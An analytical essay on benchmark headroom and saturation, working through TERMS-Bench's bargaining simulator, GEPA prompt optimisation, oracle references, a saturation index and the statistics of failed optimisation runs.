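TERMS-Bench, a bargaining benchmark from a Stanford-led team (Zhang and colleagues), is the fullest example of all three scores on one set of tasks: baseline scores for 13 language models, an optimised score from a GEPA search, and an oracle score. The paper gives the equations behind its simulated counterpart, so readers can check what information the oracle uses and estimate how well an agent could do without the hidden facts.

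### The simulated counterpart

The agent bargains over a single price between 0 and 100 for up to ten rounds. It plays the buyer in half the episodes and the seller in the rest. Each side has a limit, which is the most a buyer will pay or the least a seller will take. In each round the agent makes an offer, accepts the counterpart's latest price or walks away, and can add a message.

Equations with some randomness determine the counterpart's decision and price, and only then does GPT-5.2 write the counterpart's message. *TERMS-Bench* calculates every metric from the logged actions, so it needs no human or language model as a judge.

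The counterpart's hidden type has three parts: its limit, its urgency (from 0 to 1) and its stance, which is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. When the counterpart is a seller, it lowers its price like this:

next price = last price − c × (last price − limit)

For a neutral seller, the concession rate c is 0.12 + 0.28 × urgency. It is 0.10 higher for a conciliatory seller and 0.10 lower for an aggressive one, and it falls if the buyer has recently been raising its offers. A neutral seller with an urgency of 0.5 has a rate of 0.26 against a buyer who hasn't been raising its offers. If the seller's limit is 40 and its last price was 65, its next price is 58.5, plus or minus some noise.

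The seller never accepts less than its limit. Above the limit, its probability of accepting rises with the offer, the seller's urgency and the number of rounds played. It can walk away only from round 5 onwards, and only if the buyer's current offer is below the seller's limit.

Zhang and colleagues set up three kinds of episode, which they call regimes:

- In overlap episodes the buyer's limit is above the seller's, so a deal can benefit both.
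- Urgency-shift episodes have the same limits, but the counterpart is in more of a hurry.
- In no-deal episodes the buyer's limit is below the seller's, so the agent should leave without a deal.

They also vary the counterpart's behaviour through six families, and the agent never learns which one it faces.

| Family | How it sets prices | What its messages reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Candid | Mostly by its type | Its stance |
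| Taciturn | Mostly by its type | Nothing |
| Expressive | Reacts strongly to the agent's concessions | Its stance |
| Strategic | Reacts strongly to the agent's concessions | Nothing |
| Stochastic | Reacts moderately, with noisy prices | A little about its stance |
| Adversarial | Exploits concessions; 80% have an aggressive stance | Nothing, since they always apply pressure |

The families differ most in how their sellers respond to a buyer who concedes quickly. If the buyer raises its offers by 10 points a round, the neutral seller's concession rate falls from 0.26 to 0.21 in the Candid family and to 0.17 in the Expressive family. An aggressive seller in the Adversarial family stops conceding.

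Every agent plays 1,800 episodes, 100 for each pairing of regime and family. A deal is possible in 1,200 of them. The hidden types and random seeds are the same for every agent.

### Deal rate and surplus efficiency

The main metric is surplus efficiency, which Zhang and colleagues calculate over the 1,200 episodes in which a deal is possible:

surplus efficiency = average of (agent's gain / distance between the two limits)

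If the buyer's limit is 70 and the seller's is 40, a buyer who pays 50 gains 20 of the 30 points available and scores 0.67. A missed deal scores zero. A score of 1 means the agent always got the counterpart's exact limit, so the top of the scale is a full-information reference. Surplus efficiency also equals the agreement rate multiplied by the agent's average share of the surplus in the deals it closes.

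Each model used the same prompt for its role and the highest reasoning setting it supported, so these are baseline scores. The table shows six of the 13 models and the best of the three fixed rules. With each offer, that rule concedes 30% of the remaining distance to its limit.

| Agent | Deals closed when possible | Share of surplus in closed deals | Surplus efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 0.699 | 0.694 |
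| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 0.721 | 0.686 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.2% | 0.672 | 0.660 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 0.611 | 0.606 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 0.523 | 0.522 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 0.363 | 0.189 |
| Fixed 30% rule | 99.9% | 0.387 | 0.387 |

The deal rate is nearly saturated. Every model except GPT-4o-mini closes at least 95% of the possible deals, and so does the fixed rule. Surplus efficiency still separates the models. Among the 11 that close at least 97% of deals, it ranges from 0.522 for Doubao to 0.694 for Claude Opus 4.6, with margins of error of about 0.015. Doubao closes more deals than any other model, partly because it settles for less.

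The ranking is also fairly stable when the prices change. Zhang and colleagues reran 11 of the models with limits based on the price histories of Amazon products, and the rank correlation with the original scores was 0.90. The ranking is less stable in the hardest fifth of the original episodes, where the limits are close together or the counterpart is tough. In those episodes, the correlation with the overall ranking falls to 0.62 and Claude Opus 4.6 drops from first to fifth.

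### The GEPA experiment

Zhang and colleagues used GEPA to test whether better prompts would remove the benchmark's remaining room for improvement. The agent was GPT-5 with low reasoning effort, which was not among the original 13 models. They left the basic prompt, which contains the rules and output format, unchanged and let GEPA rewrite only an added section of strategy advice. That section began as three short heuristics, and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the new versions. The counterpart sent no messages during the search.

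The training set had 72 episodes, one for each combination of regime, family, role and opening side. The validation set had 144 and the test set 1,800, with no episode in common. Each iteration used 18 training episodes. A new prompt that passed this first check would therefore use 18 + 18 + 144 = 180 episodes, so a budget of 1,000 episodes would add at most four prompts to the pool. Zhang and colleagues don't report the total budget or the number of runs, and they print only one optimised prompt.

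Claude saw only what the agent could see, plus the score, so that it would not propose strategies that depend on hidden facts. Once a deal was done, though, Claude could still work out the counterpart's limit from the score. If a buyer with a limit of 70 pays 50 and scores 0.67, the two limits must be 30 apart, so the seller's limit is 40. Using this to learn how limits are distributed is legitimate, because the agent meets new counterparts in the test.

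The experiment's score, surplus capture, differs slightly from surplus efficiency because it includes the no-deal episodes, where the agent scores 1 for walking away and 0 otherwise. During the search, GEPA also deducted half a point for a serious rule breach, such as accepting a price beyond the agent's own limit.

| Episodes | Seed | GEPA | Gain | Gap closed | Implied oracle score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
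| Validation (144) | 0.668 | 0.735 | 0.067 | 25% | 0.94 |
| Test (1,800) | 0.674 | 0.776 | 0.102 | 38% | 0.94 |

The last column comes from rearranging the formula for gap closed:

oracle score = seed score + gain / gap closed

This gives 0.674 + 0.102 / 0.38 = 0.942 for the test set and 0.668 + 0.067 / 0.25 = 0.936 for the validation set. The two values agree within rounding.

The gain on the test set is about 20 times the standard error of 0.005 that Zhang and colleagues give for an average score, so this prompt is clearly better than the seed. The test gain exceeds the validation gain, which is unusual, but with only 144 validation episodes the difference could easily be chance.

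To compare these figures with the main results, the no-deal episodes have to come out. They make up a third of the test set. If the agent scores 1 on all of them, then:

surplus efficiency = (surplus capture − 1/3) × 3/2

This puts the seed prompt at about 0.51, GEPA's prompt at 0.66 and the oracle at 0.91. If the seed prompt lost points on the no-deal episodes, its surplus efficiency was higher than 0.51, and some of GEPA's gain may have come from leaving negotiations where no deal was possible rather than from bargaining better.

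GEPA's prompt made the agent more selective. The agreement rate over all test episodes fell about 7 points from the seed prompt's 66%. Since a deal is possible in only two thirds of episodes, the agent went from closing about 99% of possible deals to about 89%. Its average share of the surplus in closed deals rose from roughly 0.52 to 0.75, which more than made up for the lost deals. A company that needs its supplies might still prefer the seed prompt because it closes more deals.

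### Which oracle the experiment used

The paper's main text describes the oracle as Bayes-optimal for the specified distribution of types. The appendix on the GEPA experiment instead describes it as "full-information", but refers the reader to an earlier appendix for its definition.

That definition describes a policy that does not know the type. The policy assigns probabilities to about 300 possible types (20 limits, five levels of urgency and three stances), updates them after every move, and uses dynamic programming to plan from them. Unlike the agent, it knows which family it faces. It also sees the exact tone and bargaining posture behind each message, while the agent sees only the wording.

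The scores fit this definition. In a separate experiment, GPT-5's surplus efficiency rose to 0.967 when Zhang and colleagues put the counterpart's full type in its prompt. An optimal policy with the same information would score at least that high, but the oracle in the GEPA experiment scores about 0.91. The main results also imply an oracle score of about 0.91, since they list Claude Opus 4.6's 0.694 as 76.3% of the oracle's score.

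The equations also show that full information is worth nearly the whole surplus. A buyer who knows a seller's limit can offer exactly that price in every round without risking a walk-away. A neutral Candid seller with an urgency of 0.5 has a 30% chance of accepting this offer in round 1, rising to 62% in round 10. Over ten rounds, the chance of a deal is 99.9%, and it is about 96% even with an aggressive Adversarial seller.

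The GEPA comparison therefore almost certainly uses the Bayes-optimal policy with the two extra advantages. The only alternative is a full-information policy that loses several points because it can choose only among widely spaced prices, but the definition does not describe such a policy.

| Policy | What it knows about the counterpart | Surplus efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with the seed prompt | Its moves | about 0.51 |
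| GPT-5 with GEPA's prompt | Its moves | about 0.66 |
| Oracle | Its moves, family and exact cues | about 0.91 |
| GPT-5 told the type | Everything | 0.967 |

With GPT-5's informed score as the reference, GEPA's prompt closed 34% of the gap on the test set instead of 38%. The choice of oracle barely changes the percentage here, but it greatly changes what the percentage means. If the oracle were given the type, much of the remaining gap might be impossible to close. The oracle isn't given the type, so the lack of that information explains none of the remaining gap.

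*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining in supply chains, avoids this confusion by naming its two reference points separately. It measures agents against a Bayesian benchmark and uses a complete-information model only to show how the surplus would be divided if the buyer's type were known.

### How much an uninformed agent could still gain

The oracle's 0.91 is an upper limit for an ordinary agent, apart from small errors due to the oracle's coarse grid of types and prices. The Bayes-optimal score for an agent that sees only moves and messages must lie between GEPA's 0.66 and roughly 0.91. Zhang and colleagues could find it by running the same program with the family and the exact cues hidden.

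There are reasons to expect a figure near the top of that range. The exact cues can help to identify a stance in only three of the six families, because in the others they never vary. Facts about the family and the stance were also worth little to GPT-5. Its surplus efficiency was 0.610 when its prompt contained the simulator's equations, 0.608 when it also knew the family, and 0.636 when it knew the urgency and stance as well. (An optimal policy might make better use of these facts.)

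A simple strategy that needs no hidden facts also does well under the published equations. Suppose that a neutral seller with a limit of 40 and an urgency of 0.5 opens at 65. The buyer, whose limit is 70, offers 20 in every round and refuses to move. Ignoring noise, the seller's price falls as follows:

| Round | Seller's price | Buyer's share of the surplus if it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0 | 17% |
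| 2 | 58.5 | 38% |
| 3 | 53.7 | 54% |
| 4 | 50.1 | 66% |
| 5 | 47.5 | 75% |

The seller cannot walk away before round 5, so the buyer can wait until then and accept, which earns 75% of the surplus at no risk. Repeating the offer of 20 in round 5 would make the seller walk away 82% of the time. Waiting and accepting earns 59% from an aggressive seller and 86% from a conciliatory one, for an average of 73%. The buyer could do better by switching to more realistic offers in round 5 and continuing to bargain. These figures come from one example and don't predict results across the benchmark, where the limits and opening prices vary.

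GEPA's prompt instead tells the agent to accept a first offer immediately if it is worth more than half of the maximum utility, to avoid the risk of a walk-away. There is no such risk in the first four rounds. The agent also can't apply the rule reliably, because the maximum depends on the counterpart's hidden limit. A longer search, or one with more varied seeds, might well have found that waiting leads to better deals.

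### Inference, uncertainty and control

Zhang and colleagues also tried to find out why agents fall short of the oracle. They gave each model progressively more information:

1. In the base condition, the model sees only the counterpart's moves and messages.
2. In the posterior condition, it also receives a summary of the correct probabilities for the counterpart's type, updated every round.
3. In the revealed condition, it is told the actual type.

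The differences between the average earnings in these conditions divide the gap into three parts:

inference = posterior − base

uncertainty = revealed − posterior

control = oracle − revealed

The inference part is meant to measure what the model loses by forming poor beliefs, the uncertainty part what it loses because even correct beliefs leave the type in doubt, and the control part what it loses by failing to act well on full information. The three parts always add up to the whole gap, and the table gives each as a percentage of it. The paper's text omits the uncertainty figure for GPT-4o-mini and the control figure for Claude Opus 4.7, but each can be found by subtracting the model's other two figures from 100%.

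| Model | Inference | Uncertainty | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | −31% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −6% | 8% | 98% |

A negative inference figure means that the model did worse when given the correct probabilities. GPT-4o-mini apparently could not use them, and they may have distracted it. Giving it the actual type hardly helped either, so its main problem is how it bargains.

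A negative control figure means that the model, when given the type, earned more than the oracle. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the oracle's coarse grid. The simpler explanation is that the model had more information, since the oracle is never given the type. If the percentages also apply to surplus efficiency, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.66 + 1.31 × (0.91 − 0.66) = 0.99 in the revealed condition, close to the full-information maximum.

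The strongest models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.6, fall short of the oracle mostly because they choose worse offers than it does with similar beliefs. Zhang and colleagues describe Claude Opus 4.7 as limited by uncertainty, but the oracle is also uncertain about the type and acts on the same probabilities that the model receives in summary in the posterior condition. The difference between the oracle and that condition is the sum of the last two columns, which is 99% of the gap for Claude Opus 4.7 and 82% for Claude Opus 4.6. Part of the shortfall may come from the models not knowing the simulator's equations, which the oracle uses to plan ahead.

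The models' responses to messages also suggest that they use information badly. All 13 models scored 0.009 to 0.072 lower against the two core families whose messages reveal their stance than against the two whose messages reveal nothing. When Zhang and colleagues removed the messages, Grok 4.20 gained 0.042 in overlap episodes and Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.036, though Claude's gain was within the margin of error.

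### Whether the headroom is robust to prompt engineering

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the benchmark's headroom "appears to be robust to prompt-engineering efforts" with the best current optimisers. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because it tested only one optimiser (GEPA), with one seed and one agent model (GPT-5 at low reasoning effort). That search left about 62% of the gap open on the test set. Without the search budget or a curve of score against search effort, we can't tell whether the search had levelled off or barely started.

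Optimisation could also reduce the remaining gap. The oracle reaches 0.91 without knowing the counterpart's type, and models that receive good probabilities mostly fail to act on them, which better advice could address. One hand-made change, adding the simulator's equations to GPT-5's prompt, raised its surplus efficiency from 0.558 to 0.610 without giving it any facts about the individual episode. An optimiser that is also allowed to edit the scaffold could go further by writing a program that tracks the probabilities and plans the offers, as the oracle does.

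The experiment does show that it is hard to reach the top score on TERMS-Bench with a modest rewrite of the prompt. The ranking of the models may be less secure. If the no-deal episodes were scored as assumed above, GEPA raised GPT-5's surplus efficiency by about 0.15, close to the 0.17 gap between the best and worst of the 11 models that close nearly every deal. Zhang and colleagues did not optimise the prompts for those models, so the order could change if each model's prompt were optimised separately.

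## What headroom says about saturation

TERMS-Bench looks saturated by deal rate but not by surplus efficiency. To add to the confusion, people use the word "saturated" for three different conditions:

- The top models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically.
- The top scores are near the maximum mark.
- No better policy exists for an agent with the same observations and available actions.

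Each condition needs its own evidence. An evaluator can detect a statistical tie by comparing the gaps between models with the margins of error, and can tell from a single score how far it is from the maximum. To find out whether there is headroom, meaning that a better policy exists, the evaluator needs a reference such as the Bayes-optimal score.

### Each condition can hold without the others

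Models can tie far below the maximum score even when a much better policy is available. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. On one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard got past the first level, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). OpenAI then ran GPT-5.6 Sol with a harness that kept the model's earlier reasoning and condensed long histories, and the model solved all six levels.

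A benchmark can still separate models that all score near the maximum. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models were right 96 to 98% of the time on single attempts. On a stricter measure, which requires consistent success across a family of four related questions, the same five scored between 80.5% and 92.4%.

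Part of that wider spread is arithmetic. A model that is right 96% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right 0.96⁴ = 85% of the time. At 98% the figure is 92%, so a two-point gap becomes seven points. Sampling error also grows, so a wider spread does not guarantee a clearer ranking, though here the ranking is probably somewhat clearer. If each of the 136 families counts as one independent test, the gap between the best and worst of the five is about 2.9 standard errors, compared with 1.9 on single attempts.

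A model can also follow the best possible policy while scoring far below the maximum and well ahead of its rivals. In the biased-button game, a model that matched the best uninformed player's 67.8% would have no headroom left, despite being 32 points short of a perfect score.

### The saturation index

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, propose an index of how closely the top models are tied. It uses the best score s₁, the fifth-best score s₅ and the number of tasks n:

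standard error = √([s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n)

R = (s₁ − s₅) / standard error

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is close to 1 when the top five models have nearly equal scores and close to 0 when their scores are far apart. Akhtar and colleagues call a value of 0.7 or more high, 0.9 or more very high, and anything below 0.3 low or very low.

On a benchmark of 2,500 tasks where the top models score about 80%, the standard error is √(0.32/50) = 0.08, or 8 points. If the best model leads the fifth by 12 points, R is 1.5 and the index is exp(−2.25) = 0.11. If it leads by 4 points, R is 0.5 and the index is exp(−0.25) = 0.78.

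The formula divides by √n, whereas the ordinary standard error divides by n and comes to 1.1 points for this benchmark. The 4-point lead is 3.5 of these ordinary standard errors, so the index shows high saturation even though an ordinary test can easily tell the two models apart. Akhtar and colleagues chose √n because their benchmarks range from a few dozen tasks to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise have looked unsaturated because of their size. The index is therefore more useful for comparing benchmarks than for deciding whether two models differ.

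The index also does not measure how close the scores are to the maximum. Akhtar and colleagues define saturation as a tie near the benchmark's ceiling, and call a tie without that condition stagnation. But they use the best observed score as the ceiling, so the best model is always at the ceiling. MATH-500, where the top five models score 98.2 to 99.2%, has an index of 0.92. LiveBench has a higher index, 0.99, but its top scores are around 79%, so it may still have plenty of room for improvement.

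### What the index shows for 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues calculated the index for 60 text benchmarks. It was high or very high for 29 of them, including 14 where it was very high. These counts depend on the formula. Replacing √n with n kept the benchmarks in much the same order (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same category. The index for MATH-500 would drop from 0.92 to about 0.14.

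Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated. The share with a high index was 42.9% among those released in the previous two years and 54.5% among those more than five years old, but this trend was not statistically significant on its own. In a regression that included other properties, age and the number of tasks had the most consistent associations with the index. The association with the number of tasks is partly built in, because having more tasks lowers the standard error and so raises R.

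The abstract reports that making test data public does not affect a benchmark's resistance to saturation, but the study had only four private benchmarks to compare with 56 public ones. If two of the four were saturated, the 95% interval for the underlying saturation rate among private benchmarks would run from 7% to 93%. The result gives no reason to rely on keeping test data private, but it can't rule out a large benefit from doing so.

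Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age. Those with documented faults, such as wrong answers or leaked questions, were more saturated, but they were also 20 months older on average. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that repeated optimisation against a fixed target gradually brings the top scores together. Their data fit this explanation but can't establish it, because the study recorded each benchmark only once and did not measure how much optimisation it had received.

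### Low plateaus on writing benchmarks

In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) extended the index to seven writing benchmarks. Most had top scores well below the maximum, but all but one of the seven showed high saturation. The mathematics benchmarks with high saturation all had nearly perfect top scores.

Majumdar attributes the difference to a ceiling that no model can exceed, because the prompt does not determine what the right output is:

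reliability ceiling = information the prompt gives about the output / total uncertainty about the output

Suppose a story has four equally likely endings, which is two bits of uncertainty. A prompt that rules out two of them supplies one bit, so the ceiling is 0.5. Majumdar divides the shortfall into a part that more context, such as the reader's stated preferences, could remove and a part that depends on taste and has no fixed answer. The removable part resembles the value of hidden facts in the bargaining examples.

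The benchmark results are weak evidence for this ceiling. The formula measures a share of information and does not predict the score at which a writing benchmark should level off. Scores could also stay low because the judges rarely award full marks or because current models share the same faults.

The index is less reliable here because its standard error is designed for scores like accuracy. Akhtar and colleagues warn that benchmarks graded by judges need their own error estimates. Ratings usually vary less than right-or-wrong marks with the same average, so the formula tends to overstate the noise and make the models look harder to tell apart than they are. On a writing test with 100 prompts, top scores of 75% and 65% would give an index of 0.79, which counts as high saturation despite the 10-point spread.

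An evaluator could test whether missing information explains the plateau in scores by adding context to the prompts and rescoring the models. If the scores rise, missing information explains at least part of the plateau.

### How optimisation changes the diagnosis

A plateau with the default set-up may disappear after optimisation. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) gives scores for the same model under two harnesses. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model keeps. The other, a provider adapter, preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

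| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

ARC-AGI-3 seems to have at least 37 points of headroom to a perfect score with the standard harness, but has almost none with the adapter. The adapter also cost less at every effort level in the table, so extra spending does not explain the gain. The adapter changed the scaffold, and an optimiser limited to the prompt could not have restored reasoning that the standard harness discarded.

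The table also shows that optimisation can bring different systems to nearly the same score. Effort levels that were 24 points apart with the standard harness are within 1.5 points of each other with the adapter. Different models can also converge. In Aali and colleagues' study of prompting methods, the top five models' average scores were 13.7 points apart with the plain HELM prompt and 9.0 points apart when each model had its best method. A benchmark can therefore separate models by how well they cope with a poor prompt, and separate them much less once developers write better prompts.

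Optimisation can also widen a lead, as it may have done for o3 Mini on GPQA. To tell whether optimised models are tied, an evaluator therefore has to calculate the spread from optimised scores.

Some plateaus come from errors in the benchmark. If 30 of 500 coding tasks have faulty tests that reject every correct solution, a perfect programmer would score 94%. A model that scores 92% then has only 2 points left to gain, although it appears to have 8. Akhtar and colleagues cite a real case in SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks. OpenAI found that many of the tasks that models often failed had tests that rejected working code.

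Further optimisation can make this problem harder to see. If the optimiser learns what the faulty tests accept, the score can rise above 94% while the code gets worse. Before treating the last few points as headroom, the evaluator should inspect the tasks that every strong model fails. A wrong answer key is a likely explanation when several models independently give the same rejected answer.

### Reading the gain and the remaining gap together

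An optimisation experiment divides the headroom into two parts:

headroom = optimisation gain + remaining gap

The remaining gap is the distance from the optimised score to the reference. The sizes of the two parts suggest different diagnoses.

| Optimisation gain | Remaining gap | Cautious interpretation | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | The baseline was already good, and this model has little left to gain by this measure | Whether the reference is a true ceiling or just the best score on record |
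| Small | Large | The search may have failed, the model may lack an ability, or the reference may depend on hidden facts | A different optimiser, and a Bayes-optimal reference if one can be computed |
| Large | Small | The default set-up held the score down, and the benchmark may be nearly used up for anyone who optimises | Whether the gain holds on new tasks and under a second grader |
| Large | Large | Optimisation helps, and there may be more to gain | A larger search budget, and how much of the gap an uninformed agent could close |

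"Small" should mean small compared with both the sampling error and the differences that matter to the user. A 2-point gain is hard to detect on 100 tasks but can be well established on 10,000.

GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 belongs in the row with a large gain and a small remaining gap. GPT-5 on TERMS-Bench had a large gain and a large remaining gap, and better bargaining could probably close much of that gap.

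A small gain with a large gap is easy to misread. GEPA did not improve DeepSeek V4 Flash on HotpotQA, where the seed prompt scored 81.5 out of 100. Some of the missing 18.5 points may come from correct answers worded differently from the reference answer, and there is little reason to teach a model to imitate the reference wording. HealthBench's curve may have been flat because the scaffold ended nearly every run early.

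The table applies to one model at a time. A benchmark can have a small remaining gap for the strongest model but a large one for a cheaper model, so it can still be useful for measuring progress among cheaper models. No single row can show that models are tied, because that requires scores from several models.

### Humanity's Last Exam and the life of a benchmark

Large headroom at release doesn't mean a benchmark will last. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 expert questions designed to be hard for leading models. When Phan, Gatti and colleagues introduced it in January 2025, the best model scored 8%, leaving 92 points of headroom. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 74.2% with tools, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

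The two scores are not quite comparable, because the early models answered without tools such as web search. But tools probably account for only a small part of the 66-point rise. An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them, a difference of about 8 points, according to notes on its results titled *Humanity's Last Exam*.

Two older benchmarks had different histories. Their figures come from leaderboard data that Akhtar and colleagues collected. The later MATH score is for MATH-500, a subset of the original problems.

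| Benchmark | Best score at release | Later best score | Approximate time between them | Gap to 100% closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 6.9% (March 2021) | 99.2% | 4 years | 99% |
| GPQA Diamond | 38.8% (November 2023) | 87.7% | 20 months | 80% |
| HLE | 8% (January 2025) | 74.2% | 22 months | 72% |

MATH and HLE started with almost the same headroom. Over the period shown, scores rose by an average of 1.9 points a month on MATH and 3.0 on HLE. Gaining the 92 points of headroom would take about four years at the MATH rate and about two and a half at the HLE rate. Headroom measures only how many points are left to gain, and nobody knew either rate when the benchmarks came out.

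ARC benchmarks have saturated even faster. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the annual competition on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of visual puzzles, rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year. ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with the adapter less than six months later. In July, OpenAI had tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score by changing two settings, so the original score can't have been above 33%. The leaderboard headroom was therefore large that summer, but much of it depended on the harness.

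These benchmarks show that similar headroom can disappear in months or take years. They are few and not a random sample, so they can't show how long a typical benchmark lasts.

HLE also shows that people may replace a benchmark before it is saturated. In Anthropic's comparison, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 74.2%, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 67.7% and GPT-6 Astra scores 57.2%. If each model answered all 2,500 questions, Fable's 6.5-point lead over Opus is about five ordinary standard errors. The top score is still 26 points below the maximum, although no one has established how many of those points a perfect expert could earn. But Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists HLE among its legacy evaluations, and the company's main index uses HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions.

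## How far robustness to more optimisation can be shown

A finding is robust to more optimisation if it would still hold after someone searched for longer or in a different way. Often the finding is an upper limit, such as the claim that no prompt will raise a model's score above 75%. One held-out score of 80% would refute this claim. Failed searches only make it more plausible, and how much more depends on how many there were and how much they differed from each other.

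### Four claims in order of strength

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| One optimiser found no gain | Held-out scores for the seed and the returned prompt, and the effort actually used | A longer run, a luckier random seed or a better seed prompt |
| Several different optimisers found no gain | The same for each optimiser, and an account of how they differ | An optimiser that can change something the others could not |
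| The effort curve is flat over the last tenfold increase | Several runs at each budget, with intervals narrower than the smallest gain that matters | A late rise, or a plateau caused by the optimiser |
| A proof rules out a higher score | A full specification of the environment, the grader, and the agent's information and actions | An error in the proof, or a real task that differs from the specification |

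ESPO's failure to improve gpt-6 on financial analysis supported only the weakest claim, and GEPA found a gain on the same task. The conclusion that TERMS-Bench's headroom is robust also rests on results from a single optimiser. An evaluator who reports a failed search should first check that the optimiser actually searched. If it ran out of budget before testing a new prompt, or was an agent that stopped early, its failure is almost no evidence of robustness.

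Adding optimisers helps only if they are likely to miss different improvements. A convincing set might include a search over worked examples, an optimiser that rewrites prompts based on failures, one that edits the scaffold's code, and a person who knows the task. On ARC-AGI-3, a dozen prompt optimisers could all have missed GPT-6 Astra's gain of up to 60 points, because it came from a harness that preserved the model's reasoning.

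A flat curve suggests that the search didn't stop too soon, but the method may still be unable to find some improvements. The curve is stronger evidence than several failed searches only if several optimisers produced it. Showing that a curve is flat also takes many runs. Suppose an evaluator runs an optimiser five times with 1,000 attempts and five times with 10,000, and the scores at each budget have a standard deviation of 3 points. Even if the two averages are equal, the 95% interval for the change is about ±4 points. Narrowing it to ±1 would take about 70 runs at each budget, ignoring noise from the test set.

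Only a proof gives an upper bound on the score that more optimisation could reach. In the example of the buyer with one offer, anyone can check every possible offer and confirm that no uninformed policy earns more than 40 on average. Such proofs are usually possible only when the environment is fully specified. In software repair, nobody can list all the states and policies, so the only certain bound is the maximum possible score.

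A proved bound applies to the expected score, so a measured score can exceed it by luck. The best uninformed player of the biased-button game wins 67.8% of the time, but would win at least 77 games in roughly one in forty 100-game tests. The bound also assumes that the agent has only the specified information. An agent that found the answers in a log file could consistently exceed the bound.

The ceilings that Spangher and colleagues estimate for prompt search look similar to proved bounds, because they come with a tolerance and a confidence level:

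P(best score − achieved score ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

With δ = 0.05, this means 95% confidence that the best prompt is at most ε better than the one found. But the guarantee depends on assumptions that the data cannot confirm. Spangher and colleagues assume that their samplers cover the relevant pieces of advice and that the gains level off. They fit curves that must level off, so the fit doesn't test the second assumption. Their search also leaves out changes that don't break down into separate pieces, such as a different tone. Their count of undiscovered pieces tends to be too low, which can make the upper bound too low as well.

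Rankings allow an easier test, in which the evaluator optimises only the trailing model and compares its score with the leader's unoptimised score. If the trailing model still loses, that amount of optimisation would not reverse the ranking, since the leader can always keep its original prompt. In Aali and colleagues' study, Qwen3 4B with its best method still averaged about 10 points less than o3 Mini with the plain prompt. On MedCalc-Bench, o3 Mini's lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet fails the test, because Claude's best score is higher than o3 Mini's original one.

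### What twenty failed runs establish

Suppose an evaluator runs one optimiser 20 times with different random seeds, and no run beats a threshold that the evaluator set in advance. If each run has a probability p of beating it, the chance of 20 failures is (1 − p)²⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139

| Independent runs, all below the threshold | 95% upper limit on the chance that the next run beats it |
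|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

For 20 runs or more, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer. Many of the studies discussed so far ran each search only once, and one failure is compatible with a 95% chance of success on the next attempt. Even with a true success rate of 14%, another 20 runs would have a 95% chance of producing at least one success.

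A few runs can easily mislead. One of GEPA's three longest runs on HotpotQA reached 0.57, but an evaluator who had only the other two would have reported that no run reached 0.5.

The calculation also treats every score as exact. On a finite test set, a prompt whose true score equals the threshold will score below it about half the time. The upper limit on the chance of a truly good run could therefore be closer to 28%. It could be higher still if all the runs share one test set, because an unlucky draw of tasks would lower all their scores.

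The 14% applies to one optimiser with one seed prompt, budget, model and scaffold. It provides no information about other optimisers, scaffolds or models, because the evaluator has observed no runs with them.

### A ten-problem search on teams of models

Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, drew a broad conclusion from a very short search. They had teams of four language models discuss a problem for four rounds and then vote. The teams did worse than their best-informed member, even when a notice identified that member. To check that this did not depend on the notice's wording, they optimised it with GEPA. The search used 10 problems per task and ran for 10 iterations on an exercise called NASA Moon Survival and 5 on each of five standard benchmarks. They concluded that the bottleneck was the discussion, "not prompt phrasing".

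The Moon exercise, in which teams rank 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing, is poor support for that conclusion. GEPA's notice cut the ranking error from 23.2 to 16.8, while the expert alone had an error of 13.6:

gap closed = (23.2 − 16.8) / (23.2 − 13.6) = 67%

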